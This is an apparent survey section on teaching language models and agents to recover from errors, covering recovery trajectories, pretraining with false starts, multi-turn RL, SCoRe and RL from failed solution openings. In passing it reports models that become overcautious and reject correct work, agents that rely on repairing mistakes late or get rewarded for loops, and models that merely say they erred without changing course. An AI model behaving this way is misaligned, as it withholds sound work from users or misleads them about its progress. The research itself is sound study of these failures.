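For agents, *State-OPD* (2026) shows the teacher only the state of the interaction and hides the student's earlier reasoning, so the student's false conclusions should be less likely to mislead the teacher. *UOPD* (2026) uses the teacher's uncertainty about the student's actions to decide when the teacher takes over, and trains the student on the corrections.

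*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses the fact that a teacher can often recognise an error it would have built on when continuing the solution. When the teacher was asked to list the errors in wrong solutions, between 73% and 81% of those it listed were real, however badly it continued from the same text. In the paper's method, the teacher criticises a wrong solution using the reference answer, and the student rewrites the solution from the last error onwards. The teacher then scores the rewrite with the criticism still in its context, while the student learns to produce the rewrite without the criticism. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. Removing the reference answer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the criticism lowered it by 5.9.

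## Does fine-tuning on mistakes and corrections teach recovery?

Fine-tuning on mistakes and corrections teaches some recovery, but models trained this way still fail to recover from most of their errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test, in which an agent that operates desktop programs took over runs that had already gone wrong. After fine-tuning on mistakes and corrections, the agent completed the task from 10.3% of these starting points, compared with 0.35% before. Training on the same amount of error-free data left the rate at 0.35%.

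### How recovery trajectories are built

A recovery trajectory contains a mistake, a recognition that something is wrong, and a repair. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful coding runs already included a recovery from an error. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before the failure became irreversible in only 37% of failed runs. A teacher model's successful runs show how to repair the teacher's mistakes, which may not be the student's, so developers also build recovery trajectories deliberately.

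The mistakes in the training data can come from the model itself, come from another model, or be synthetic. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cuts off a model's own failed attempts partway through, has the model continue from there, and keeps the continuations that reach the right answer. When the mistakes come from another model's failed runs, the model being trained might never make them. Synthetic mistakes are the easiest to produce. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes an expert's run, inserts a wrong tool call, an error message, and a thought noting that the call failed, and uses the expert's original next step as the correction.

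Developers normally mask the mistake and train the student only on the recognition and the repair. If $R$ is the set of token positions in those two parts, the SFT loss becomes

$$-\sum_{t \in R} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Here is how a developer might turn the discount agent's failed run into a training example:

| Part | Content | Written by | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix how the website calculates discounts | User | No |
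| Mistake | Edits the leftover file and writes a test that imports it | Student | No |
| Hint | The error happened at turn 5 | Developer | Deleted before training |
| Recognition | Traces which file the checkout page loads and finds that it is the other one | Repairing model | Yes |
| Repair | Undoes the edit, changes the file in use and corrects the test | Repairing model | Yes |
| Tool replies | Search results and test results | Environment | No |

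The repairing model can be the student itself or a stronger teacher. The hint makes a successful repair more likely, and deleting it means the student must learn to find the error from the history alone. The developer keeps the example only if the website then calculates discounts correctly. Some safety training uses similar examples, in which an answer begins to comply with a harmful request and then refuses.

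### Mistakes in pretraining

The best-controlled early evidence comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems that are solved by calculating one quantity after another. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on. For example, if a class has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and twice as many pens as pencils, starting with the pens is a mistake because the number of pencils hasn't been calculated yet.

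Ye and colleagues inserted false starts like this into the training solutions, each followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then a correct step. With false starts inserted at half of the steps, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so adding more mistakes meant training on fewer problems.

The table shows accuracy averaged over all their test sets, with and without the mistakes masked. The first column gives the percentage chance of a false start at each step.

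| Training | Not masked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 91.8% | – |
| Pretraining with mistakes (20%) | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pretraining with mistakes (50%) | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA with the fewest added weights (20%) | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Error-free pretraining, then the best LoRA setting (20%) | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning (20%) | 96.9% | 96.9% |

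LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. At best, it barely improved a model pretrained on error-free data, and with few added weights it made the model worse. Full fine-tuning could substitute for pretraining on mistakes, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend putting mistakes and corrections in the pretraining data.

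A model pretrained without mistakes needed only a small adjustment to detect false starts with 99% accuracy. But when Ye and colleagues used such a detector to make the model rewrite each faulty step, its accuracy on a set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A model pretrained on corrections reached about 95%.

Other models may not need to learn correction in pretraining. Ye and colleagues pretrained their base models on data without corrections, whereas a current base model's training data probably includes many. Hu and colleagues got their improvement from a single pass through 8,577 examples. Repair is also unusually simple in the mathematics problems, because a false start changes nothing outside the text and the special token cancels it.

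Training between pretraining and fine-tuning might also help, though the evidence is weak. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fill in missing functions before fine-tuning it on agent runs. Among SWE-bench Verified runs that encountered an error message, the share that ended with a correct patch rose from 24.8% to 28.8%. The increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, given about 450 such runs per model, and the added training didn't consist of mistakes and corrections.

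### Joining failed runs to successful ones

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds recovery trajectories for agents without using a teacher. The agent attempts each task many times using Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to promising points in earlier attempts and tries other actions from there. This produces failed and successful runs that start with the same actions.

The agent then rereads each failed run and labels its steps good, bad or uncertain, as the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes. The software cuts the run at the first step the agent can tell is wrong and attaches the successful run:

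$$(\text{shared opening},\ \text{failed steps up to the cut},\ \text{reflection},\ \text{successful steps}).$$

The reflection is a short statement about the error. Cutting the failed attempt early matters because a correction at the end would teach the agent to react only after finishing it. Because the agent chooses where to cut, the agent is never trained to notice an error that it can't yet recognise. Yuan and colleagues repeat the process with the improved agent, which learns to correct errors earlier.

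In three simulated environments, this method beat the baselines by 5.59%, and the spliced runs were better training data than an expert's runs. But splicing has a weakness, because the successful steps come from a run in which the failed steps never happened. In the discount example, the spliced record would go from the wrong edit straight to the right file, with tool replies from a repository where nobody had touched the leftover file. An agent could learn from this to change course, but not to undo the wrong edit.

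Later methods continue from the state that the mistake produced. Hu and colleagues recreate that state by replaying the failed run's actions. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, save a snapshot of the whole virtual machine when a command-line agent fails, and have a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. They tell the stronger model that the attempt failed but not why, and give it a detailed procedure for inspecting what the attempt left behind. The student trains on the repair with only a brief version of these instructions.

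Other 2026 work changes where the corrections come from. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) compares successes and failures by different models on the same task, with the same disturbance injected, and turns the differences into written advice. The software strips this advice from the training inputs, so the agent doesn't need it later. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) applies splicing to RL for coding tasks, and a second model proposes ways forward. The agent eventually solved 18.9% of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with 8.1% under ordinary RL. It trained on these tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

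### Recovery data against clean data

Hu and colleagues' tasks took more than 60 steps on average and often involved several programs. In one run, an agent invented charges at step 14 instead of looking up seven real payment profiles. The agent saved the invented figures in a memo and, 50 steps later, put them in a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

The training data was built from failed runs by six agents, each replayed to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. The student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then tried to finish the task with increasingly specific hints. A stronger model took over only if the student never succeeded, and the student wrote 78.4% of the repairs.

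Training helped most when the mistake was recent. These are the student's recovery rates on failures that it had produced before training:

| Steps since the mistake | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 9.7% |
| 15 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

The agent could see only its 20 most recent screenshots. After 25 steps, the screen where it made the mistake was no longer in its context, so practice at reading the visible history would not have helped. The agent would have had to go back to the original program to find the evidence.

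Training on the recovery data also raised the student's success rate on whole tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on the same number of tokens of clean demonstrations raised it only to 13.8%. Some of the improvement in recovery may therefore come from the student becoming a better agent overall. However, general ability doesn't guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent, completed 66.9% of the tasks but recovered from only 12.0% of the states in its own failed runs. The trained student recovered from 14.9% of the same states, a difference of only five recoveries (26 against 21).

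Xie and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, fine-tuning on recoveries raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 20.2% to 25.8%. That is five more tasks, which could be chance, and they didn't compare this training with fine-tuning on the same teacher's ordinary runs.

### Teaching a model to start again

An agent sometimes has to undo its mistakes, but a model that has read a wrong solution could ignore it. Cheng and colleagues tried to teach this to GPT-OSS-20B, the model that wrong drafts harmed most in their experiments, using a method they call fallback fine-tuning.

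They began with 40,000 mathematics questions and collected draft solutions from five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the mistakes were therefore the student's own and others were borrowed. GPT-OSS-20B checked each draft, and they kept only the checks whose verdict agreed with the known answer. They then built two sets of examples:

- For 40,000 wrong drafts, the target was the check, a statement that the draft was incorrect and the problem needed fresh thought, and a correct solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing any draft.
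- For 40,000 right drafts, the target was the check and a statement that the model could reuse the draft's answer.

The drafts were part of the prompt, so the model wasn't trained to write them. Cheng and colleagues updated all the model's weights in one pass through the 80,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for comparison, the untrained model's score without a draft.

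| Benchmark | No draft | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The gain is large only on AIME 2024, where the test used ten problems. Accuracy with a wrong draft stayed below accuracy with no draft in every test. RL on the same questions, with a reward only for the final answer, helped less, adding 1.9 to 5.0 points.

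Removing the instruction to check each draft first worked better than either. Without it, the untrained model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft in its context, about the same as the fine-tuned model with the instruction. On the other three benchmarks it scored 46.6%, 30.1% and 42.3%, much better than the fine-tuned model. The instruction had therefore caused much of the problem that the training repaired.

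The training also lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points when the model was given a correct draft. On three of the four benchmarks, the fine-tuned model scored lower with a correct draft than the untrained model did with no draft. The fine-tuned model could have answered correctly by accepting the draft, so it must often have rejected correct work or failed to finish. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it became too cautious or spent too much effort on checking.

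### Does the model learn to make the mistakes?

Training on mistakes could make a model more likely to repeat them. Masking the mistakes during training is the usual safeguard, but Ye and colleagues' pretrained models did well without it. When trained on data with false starts at 20% of steps, the unmasked model made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem, even on long problems.

This is because their mistakes were scattered. Suppose two of ten possible next steps are correct, and half the training examples contain a wrong step, spread evenly over the other eight. Each wrong step then appears 6.25% of the time and each correct one 25%, so a model that favours the most probable step will nearly always choose a correct one.

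An agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so its real errors aren't scattered like this. This repetition may be why Lauffer and colleagues' larger coding agent needed masking. Masking also mattered for Ye and colleagues when they fine-tuned only a few added weights. For agents, masking is the safer choice because it has little downside.

Masking doesn't stop a model from learning to expect mistakes. If nearly every training example contains an error, the model can learn to look for one even when the work is correct. Including correct work should help, but Cheng and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect drafts, and their model still made much less use of the correct ones.

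### Do the recorded mistakes go out of date?

As the student improves, its mistakes change and a fixed dataset goes out of date, a weakness that Lauffer and colleagues noted in their own method. Hu and colleagues tested recovery on failures from the model before training, so the 10.3% recovery rate may not apply to the mistakes the trained model makes.

Developers can collect new mistakes as training goes on. Yuan and colleagues rebuild their data after each round. Xie and colleagues fine-tune the model first, then use RL with a queue of its recent failures. The model makes 16 attempts to recover from each failure drawn from the queue. New failures go to the front, and the oldest drop out. The model scored 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with this method, compared with 28.0% with ordinary RL. But the ordinary version never practised recovery from saved failures, so the six-task difference doesn't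 show that fresh failures are better than old ones.

The match may not need to be close. Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, made by copying the start of a later step in the correct solution to an earlier point. Some of these weren't mistakes, because the step was already possible at the earlier point. With a 10% chance of a fake mistake at each step, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% for real mistakes at the same rate. At 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6%, whereas real mistakes at that rate gave the best results.

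Xie and colleagues argue that hand-made errors may differ too much from the ones an agent makes naturally, but they don't test this directly. The mathematics result is only weak evidence against their concern, because an agent can misunderstand a repository in many different ways and false starts don't have that variety.

### Does it learn only to say that it was wrong?

A model could learn to write "the previous step was a mistake" and then carry on as before. Cheng and colleagues' results show that this can partly happen. When their fine-tuned model correctly rejected the draft, it scored 38.7% on AIME 2025, 30.5% on HMMT 2024 and 45.3% on HMMT 2025, which is 10 to 13 points below the scores of the model before fine-tuning when it was given no draft. The gap remained even though the fine-tuning solutions had been written without a draft. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model did reach its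 no-draft level.

Another problem was that the fine-tuned model didn't always reject the wrong draft. Assuming nearly all its right answers came after a correct rejection, it rejected the wrong draft about 77% of the time on AIME 2024 and about 53% of the time on AIME 2025. This would explain much of the difference in results between the two benchmarks.

Agents show a similar gap between recognition and repair. After training, Hu and colleagues' student model flagged a problem in 31.9% of its attempts, up from 19.8%, but completed the task in only 10.3%. The training changed more than the model's wording, since completing the task requires a repair. Before any recovery training, even telling the six agents where to find a mistake in another program didn't help much. They returned to the right program in 93% of runs but recovered in only 9%.

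Checking the outcome of each training example removes repairs that don't work, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's next action depends on recognising the mistake. In the synthetic examples of *Agentic-DPO*, the correct next action is the same whether or not the mistake occurred, so a model can learn that action without using the thought before it. An example that requires the agent to undo its edit to the leftover file is better, because that action makes sense only if the agent has recognised the mistake.

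## Does multi-turn reinforcement learning fix it?

Multi-turn reinforcement learning (RL) fixes part of the problem. The model trains on its own runs, so it practises continuing after its own mistakes, and RL can make agents better at recovering from errors. But one reward for a whole run gives little information about which turn went wrong, and a model that rarely makes a certain mistake rarely practises repairing it. RL improves recovery more when some training runs start after a mistake has already been made.

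### States, actions and weights

Li and colleagues write SFT, DAgger, on-policy distillation and RL as versions of one objective. Each update solves

$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\big[\, w(s,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big] - \lambda\,\Omega_i(\theta).$$

Here $s$ is a history, $a$ is an action in response to it, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that action, or away from it if $w$ is negative. $\Omega_i$ is an optional penalty for changing the model too much, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The methods differ in where the histories and actions come from and in what weight they use.

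| Method | States | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher runs | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
| DAgger | A mixture, increasingly the student's | Teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's) |
| RL | Student's | Student's | Advantage (how much better the result was than average) |
| Scheduled sampling | A mixture, increasingly the student's | From the training text | 1 |
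| SFT on recoveries | Those after a mistake | A repair | 1 |

Li and colleagues did not include the last two rows in their comparison, but the rows fit the same formula. They also clearly show the flaw in scheduled sampling, which takes its actions from a text written for a different state.

In RL, the states and the actions both come from the student, so the mismatch between training and use disappears, provided that the training tasks resemble the real ones. But RL has no source of better actions than the student itself, and can therefore teach only through the weight on the actions the student takes. If the discount agent never undoes its edit to the leftover file, no reward can make undoing it more likely, whereas a DAgger teacher could demonstrate it.

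### One reward for a long run

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts each task $N$ times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}.$$

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's weight.

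Suppose that in one of the two successes, the discount agent edited the leftover file at turn 5, noticed the mistake at turn 7 and undid the edit. Training on that run makes both the wrong edit and the repair more likely. Over many attempts, training makes the wrong edit less likely, because runs with it fail more often than runs without it. But if the agent nearly always repairs the edit in time, runs with and without the edit earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to discourage it.

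A group also provides no training signal if all its attempts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all 16 will fail 72% of the time. At a 98% success rate, all 16 will succeed equally often. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that the strength of the training signal follows the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is largest at 50% and approaches zero as the success rate nears 0% or 100%.

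Extra attempts help less than expected because models tend to repeat the same failures. Chen and colleagues sampled independent solutions to short programming problems from two small open models. About 78% of the failed solutions gave exactly the same failing test output as an earlier attempt at the same problem. Training can make this repetition worse. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a collapse it calls the Echo Trap, in which an agent falls into repetitive reasoning and the rewards within a group of attempts stop varying.

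Rare mistakes are a separate difficulty, because RL trains the agent on the states after a mistake only as often as the agent reaches them. If the discount agent edits the wrong file in 2% of its attempts and undoes the edit in 10% of those, only one attempt in 500 contains the repair.

RL can also reinforce loops. Lauffer and colleagues removed successful runs from their training data when the agent kept repeating itself. RL would count those runs as full successes and give each repetition a positive weight. Li and colleagues' failure analysis doesn't show RL adding loops or removing many. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned a main cause to each failed run of their 4-billion-parameter student. Based on the published percentages, about 36 of the 466 runs ended in a loop without a submitted patch before RL, and about 31 did afterwards. SFT reduced the number to about 3. Like their other RL results, this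 is weak evidence because the RL student had so few training tasks.

### Better recovery without better steps

The most direct evidence on what multi-turn RL changes comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the same situations before and after it was trained with GRPO. Half of the situations came from the original model's runs and half from the trained model's. Each version proposed 16 next actions per situation, and the researchers compared the average quality.

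They used two tasks where software can score each step. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, and each move's score is the value of the position it leads to, assuming every later move is perfect. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes and revises a program over up to ten turns, and each turn's score is the share of unit tests its code passes.

The trained model proposed better actions in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. When a wrong action was inserted just before the point of comparison, it proposed better actions in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. It also finished the task from these states more often, at 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. The finishing rates alone would prove little, because the trained model also does better from the start of a task. The comparison of next actions is stronger evidence,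 because the trained model's advantage in that comparison appears only after an error.

During training on the programming task, the reward for the whole run rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a single step fell by 0.097. In the two-state example, this corresponds to an agent that goes off track slightly more often but returns much more often. This is expected when the reward doesn't penalise a mistake the agent later repairs. But the programming score may exaggerate the decline in step quality, because a turn spent finding out why a test fails can be useful even if the code from that turn passes fewer tests.

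An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to recover from than inserted ones, because the agent usually had some reason for making them, and that reason is still in its context.

If RL mainly improves recovery, its benefit should shrink when the model has no time to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns and telling the model the limit. They also trained a version called BudgetMix, which keeps the same reward but picks a different limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward, so mistakes that take many turns to repair are more likely to make it fail. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

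| Task and model | Turns allowed | Before RL | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake, 4B | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming, 4B | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming, 4B | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Programming, 8B | 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Programming, 8B | 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

When limited to a quarter of the turns, models trained with ordinary RL did worse than they had before training. Some of this drop may come from a lack of practice with short limits rather than from worse steps. But BudgetMix also stopped the decline in the quality of single steps during training, which suggests that the ordinary reward had encouraged the agent to rely on fixing mistakes later. Such an agent is risky where it can't undo its actions.

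### Credit for single turns

Researchers have also tried giving each turn its own weight. The ideal is close to AggreVaTe, which weights an action by how the task turns out if a competent policy takes over afterwards. On FrozenLake, software can compute this value exactly, and Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding each move with it made results more stable across different turn limits.

Most tasks have no such calculation. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, estimates the value by comparing what different attempts did from the same state. With a quarter of the turns on FrozenLake, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 28.7% to 38.4%. On BFCL, a test of calling software tools, it raised the score only from 2.5% to 3.4%, probably because two attempts at a tool-use task seldom reach the same state, while many attempts pass through the same square of a small grid.

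The benefit was inconsistent even on the grid. When allowed all the turns, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.5% after training with GiGPO and 78.0% after training with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accurate scores for single turns help but are rarely available for realistic tasks.

*RIPPLE* (2026) first trains a coding agent on recovery trajectories in which a teacher has inserted a critique wherever a repair is still possible. It then uses RL with separate scores for three parts of a recovery: when the agent stops to reconsider, what it thinks went wrong, and what it does about it. Only the tests determine whether the task succeeded. The separate scores address the weakness of fine-tuning on recoveries, which can teach a model to write critiques even when they are wrong or don't change what it does next.

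### Training the second attempt

Researchers used RL to teach self-correction before agents were common. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer a mathematics problem and then revise its answer without being told whether it was right. After fine-tuning on written examples of corrections, the model made different mistakes from those in the examples, a problem called covariate shift. It also tended to learn the easier strategy of giving its best answer first and barely changing it.

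SCoRe trains a model on its own attempts in two stages. In the first stage, RL rewards the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This stops the model from learning only to improve its first answer. In the second stage, RL trains both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

On a set of competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 5.8% of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4%. With Self-Refine, which only prompts a model to criticise and revise its work, those figures were 3.2% and 4.2%, so accuracy fell slightly on the second attempt.

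SCoRe also included an early form of starting RL from saved mistakes. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues collected first attempts from the original model and used them as fixed starting points for training second attempts. This helped most when data was limited and in the second stage of training, when the model's own first attempts had already changed.

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model was trained with a message such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, with no explanation of the error. This raised multi-turn accuracy by up to 14% without lowering first-turn accuracy. The task is easier than SCoRe's because the message signals that the answer was wrong, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to keep it.

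Training a model to revise doesn't necessarily make it better at answering when it can't revise. Chen and colleagues retested SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using mathematics, programming and science problems that the models hadn't trained on. The models gave one answer per attempt and couldn't revise it. SCoRe averaged 60.7% on Qwen and 59.3% on Olmo, compared with 63.1% and 60.4% for GRPO. On Olmo, SCoRe was slightly worse than no training. When the models instead trained on the test problems and had 24 tries at each, SCoRe solved more than GRPO on both Qwen (78.7% against 77.8%) and Olmo (82.7% against 78.0%).

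In Chen and colleagues' own method, LEAF, the model first retries problems with feedback and then acts as its own teacher, with the version that can see the earlier attempt scoring answers written by the version that can't, as in on-policy distillation. LEAF averaged 64.7% and 63.0% on the new problems with the two models. Fine-tuning on successful answers from the same exploration, rewritten to remove references to earlier attempts, gave only 58.2% with both. The successful answers were therefore less useful as text to copy than as a basis for scoring the model's own answers.

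### Planted wrong answers

Nam and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models resist wrong answers in their context. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions using PPO, an RL algorithm that learns to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing attempts in a group. One version of the training used normal prompts, while the other planted wrong answers in the prompts, and the model still had to answer correctly to earn its reward.

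They trained separate models for logical and social reasoning. They trained the logical reasoning models on school science questions (ARC), then tested them on ARC and two tests not used in training, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They trained the social reasoning models on questions about what people believe and intend, then tested them on similar questions and two tests not used in training, which covered social situations and motives. In each test, the conversation included either three wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns or one wrong suggestion from the user. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each set of three tests.

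| Model | Reasoning | Assistant errors: before | Ordinary RLVR | Planted errors | User error: before | Ordinary RLVR | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 | 12.7 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Logical | 22.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Logical | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Social | 42.6 | 46.3 | 62.7 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
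| Gemma-2-2B | Social | 15.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 | 13.4 | 22.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Social | 45.8 | 47.3 | 65.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 61.0 |

Ordinary RLVR barely helped. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points after assistant errors and lowered it by half a point after user errors. It trained on the model's own output throughout, but the prompts contained no wrong answers, so the model had little chance to practise resisting them.

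Nam and colleagues report that planted errors raised accuracy over ordinary RLVR by a relative 43% after assistant errors and 60% after user errors. The averages in the table give 38% and 60%, or about 16 and 20 percentage points. Much of the gain after user errors comes from one low score. After ordinary RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4% on the ARC questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, down from 71.6% before training. If that score had stayed at 71.6%, the gain from planted errors would have been 46%. The published results also list the same MMLU-Pro scores for that model's trained versions after assistant errors as after user errors, which looks like a copying mistake.

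The gains are also uneven. Qwen3-4B improved a lot on social reasoning and not at all on logical reasoning. It had almost no room to improve on ARC, where it already scored 95% after three wrong answers. It had much more room on GPQA, where it scored 43% with a clean context and 17% after three wrong answers, but planted-error training raised the lower score only to 18%. Whatever it learned from easy science questions, where the planted answers did little harm, didn't carry over to the hard ones in GPQA.

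Every planted answer in this experiment was wrong, so a model could improve its score somewhat just by learning to avoid whatever answer it has been shown. That can't be the whole effect, because a guess among the three remaining options would be right only a third of the time, and several scores are far higher. Since users are often right, testing the trained models with correct suggestions would show how often they reject those too.

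Nam and colleagues also tested the models on their own mistakes. Each model answered a question up to three times, with its earlier attempts in the context and no feedback. On GPQA, models trained with planted errors solved more questions within three attempts than models trained with ordinary RLVR: 41.9% versus 40.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, 54.0% versus 53.0% for Qwen3-4B, and 34.9% versus 26.8% for Gemma. However, Gemma's first-attempt accuracy was 6.6 points lower. On one of the social tests, no model gained more than 2 points.

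They explain the difference by distinguishing the ability to resist an earlier error from the ability to find a new idea. A planted error can make a model fail a question it would otherwise get right, and training can restore its ability to answer. A model's own errors occur mostly on questions it can't answer, so correcting them requires both abilities.

Cheng and colleagues found a similarly small effect from ordinary RL, which generally helped GPT-OSS-20B less than fallback fine-tuning did. They suggest that rewarding the final answer doesn't teach a model to start again after finding an error. But they say only that the RL training data was the same set of problems they used for fine-tuning. If the RL prompts didn't include drafts, the model never practised the situation in the test, and the result is weak evidence of what RL could teach.

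### Starting from the model's own failures

RL can also start an attempt partway through a failed one, which gives the model practice with its own rare mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of this. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, 128 times. On 2,147 of the problems, the model failed only one to seven times.

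For each of these problems, they took one wrong solution and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They measured how often the model could still reach the right answer from each point, and kept the opening whose success rate was closest to 50%. This opening became part of the prompt. The model continued it 16 times and was rewarded for correct final answers. Because the mistake was in the prompt, training never made it more probable, which is the same effect as masking.

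They compared this with several kinds of ordinary RL. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests, then the results of a recovery test on 131 problems. In the recovery test, each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own solutions, either wrong or correct.

| Training | Five tests | From the start | After 30% of a wrong solution | After 30% of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
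| None | 40.6 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| RL on all 7,500 problems | 40.9 | – | – | – |
| RL on the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7 | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| RL on 2,147 new, harder problems | 44.0 | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| RL from failed openings, chosen for a 50% success rate | 44.5 | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| RL from failed openings, all cut halfway | 44.3 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Training on new, harder problems raised the average score almost as much as training on failed openings, but it didn't improve recovery. The harder problems also had success rates near 50%, so they gave an equally strong training signal. After a wrong opening, the model trained on them lost 16.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model and 6.5 for the model trained on failed openings. Recovery therefore improved because the model practised from its own mistakes, not because it became better at mathematics.

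The recovery test's weakness is that each model continued its own wrong solutions, so the openings differed between models. If training on failed openings made the remaining mistakes occur later in a solution, the first 30% would contain fewer of them, and recovery would look better than it is. Giving every model the same wrong openings would prevent this.

Training on failed openings made the model worse at continuing from correct ones, where it scored 65.5%, compared with 70.3% for the untrained model. It apparently became more willing to abandon its earlier work, whether or not that work was right. Fallback fine-tuning had the same side effect, but it was much larger. Mixing in correct openings might reduce the effect, but Kim and colleagues didn't try this. They did add the problems that the model often failed, with ordinary prompts, and the average score dropped to 42.3%.

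As the model improved, its recorded failures became outdated, and scores stopped rising after 600 training steps. The researchers then collected new failures from the improved model and trained it for another 600 steps, which raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%. Continuing with the old failures brought no improvement, but a half-point gain is too small to show that using new ones matters much.

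The cutting point made little difference to training. Cutting every wrong solution at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length gave scores between 43.9% and 44.3% on the five tests. This may be because the model could nearly always solve these problems. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut up a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's failed solutions to AIME 2026, a harder competition. In the examples it shows, the model often succeeded when it continued from early in a solution, but past a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. If every attempt from a late starting point fails, the group gives no training signal, so on hard tasks the starting point probably needs to be chosen more carefully.

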